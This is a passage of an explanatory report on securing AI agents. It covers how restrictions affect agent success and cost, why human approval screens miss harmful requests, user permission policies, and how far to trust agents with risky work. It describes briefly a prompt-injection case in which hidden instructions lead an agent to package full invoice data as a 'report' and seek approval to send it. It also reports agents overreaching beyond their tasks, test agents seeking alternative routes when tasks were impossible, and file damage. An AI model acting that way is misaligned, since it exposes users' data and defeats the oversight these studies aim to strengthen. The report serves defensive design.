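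Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how stricter settings affect agents when no attacker is present. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks, first in an open environment and then under restrictions like those many businesses use: a short list of permitted network destinations, files that the agent could mostly read but not change, and no administrator rights. Under the restrictions, every combination's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%.

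Grok 4.5 kept the most success but had the largest rise in cost. A company that chooses a model from results in an open environment may therefore get a different trade-off between success and cost than it expected.

Removing administrator rights, the mildest restriction, caused much of the loss. It alone cut GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%, and the full set of restrictions lowered it only a little further, to 53.9%. If a company's agents already lack administrator rights, also limiting their network and file access might reduce their success only slightly more, at least with that model.

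Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the restrictions because they required something the policy forbade. In many other failures, the agent kept trying until its time ran out, or finished with a wrong answer. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they found each limit only when an action failed. An agent that knows its limits might stop sooner. That would save money and could also make overstepping less likely, because OpenAI's test agents looked for another way out when their tasks had no legitimate solution.

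### Approval without reading

Approval works only if the person asked can recognise a harmful request. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

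They asked 80 volunteers to judge such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
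| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and each decision took 17 seconds longer than with the short description. Someone who approved 100 requests a day would spend an extra 28 minutes on them.

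The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so they had little time to get bored. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, perhaps because most are safe, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. They may pay more attention to plans because plans are easier to understand and come up less often.

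Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

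Approval is no more reliable when the agent is overstepping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them beyond its task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In another group, an automatic reviewer handled the safe actions and referred all seven overreaching ones to the user, but people still approved 46% of them.

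Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but which few would mind. Reading private messages was also outside the task, but 43% of the people with the automatic reviewer allowed it.

Yan also tested standing rules, in which users decided in advance whether the agent could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data. These rules blocked less overreach than individual approval did. Users chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, although "never" was available, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. The size of the difference is uncertain because the group was small and Yan recruited some of its members later than the other groups.

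A company should therefore ask people for approval less often and give them more information. It can use enforced limits to block actions it would never allow, automatic review for routine actions, and human approval for the few decisions that need judgement, such as signing a contract. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could leave out an important one.

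### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Besides recommending controls, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

Companies already use agents for more than this. Anthropic names four that use automatic review as their normal setting. Among them, Adobe has agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, and Garner Health made automatic review the default for all 550 employees. These examples show that some large businesses use agents for nontrivial work, but Anthropic chose them to promote its product, so they aren't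 evidence of what a typical company does.

These uses are closer to the agencies' advice than they first appear. A wrong price on a live page in 90 countries would be a serious error, but Adobe's agents propose changes for engineers to review. Nuro's agents also leave finished changes for people to review in the morning. If the agents can't publish anything themselves, they can complete no more than a draft alone. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

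The agencies advise organisations to avoid high-risk tasks, but they also describe how to handle high-impact actions, such as by issuing credentials only when needed and requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records. An organisation that strictly followed the first recommendation would rarely need the second. The agencies probably expect many organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks anyway. They present their caution as temporary, to last until security practices, tests and standards mature.

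A strict ban would also have drawbacks. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards tools with less oversight. The payroll company Gusto adopted automatic review because its engineers were bypassing permission checks to avoid constant prompts. If a company forbids agents for useful work, some employees will probably use them without telling anyone, and no threat model will cover those agents.

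Whether a task is "low-risk" seems better judged by the harm that remains after controls than by the subject of the work, provided the company has tested the controls instead of assuming that they work. The parser agent reads private code, which many companies would call sensitive, so a strict judgement by subject would rule it out. But if it can open only one repository, can't send data out and can produce only a draft, the remaining harm is small.

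Some agents have no such boundary. An assistant that reads outsiders' email, has access to confidential files and must reply without anyone checking needs all three abilities to do its job. For that kind of agent, the agencies' advice is right as it stands, and the company should give the work to a person or redesign it.
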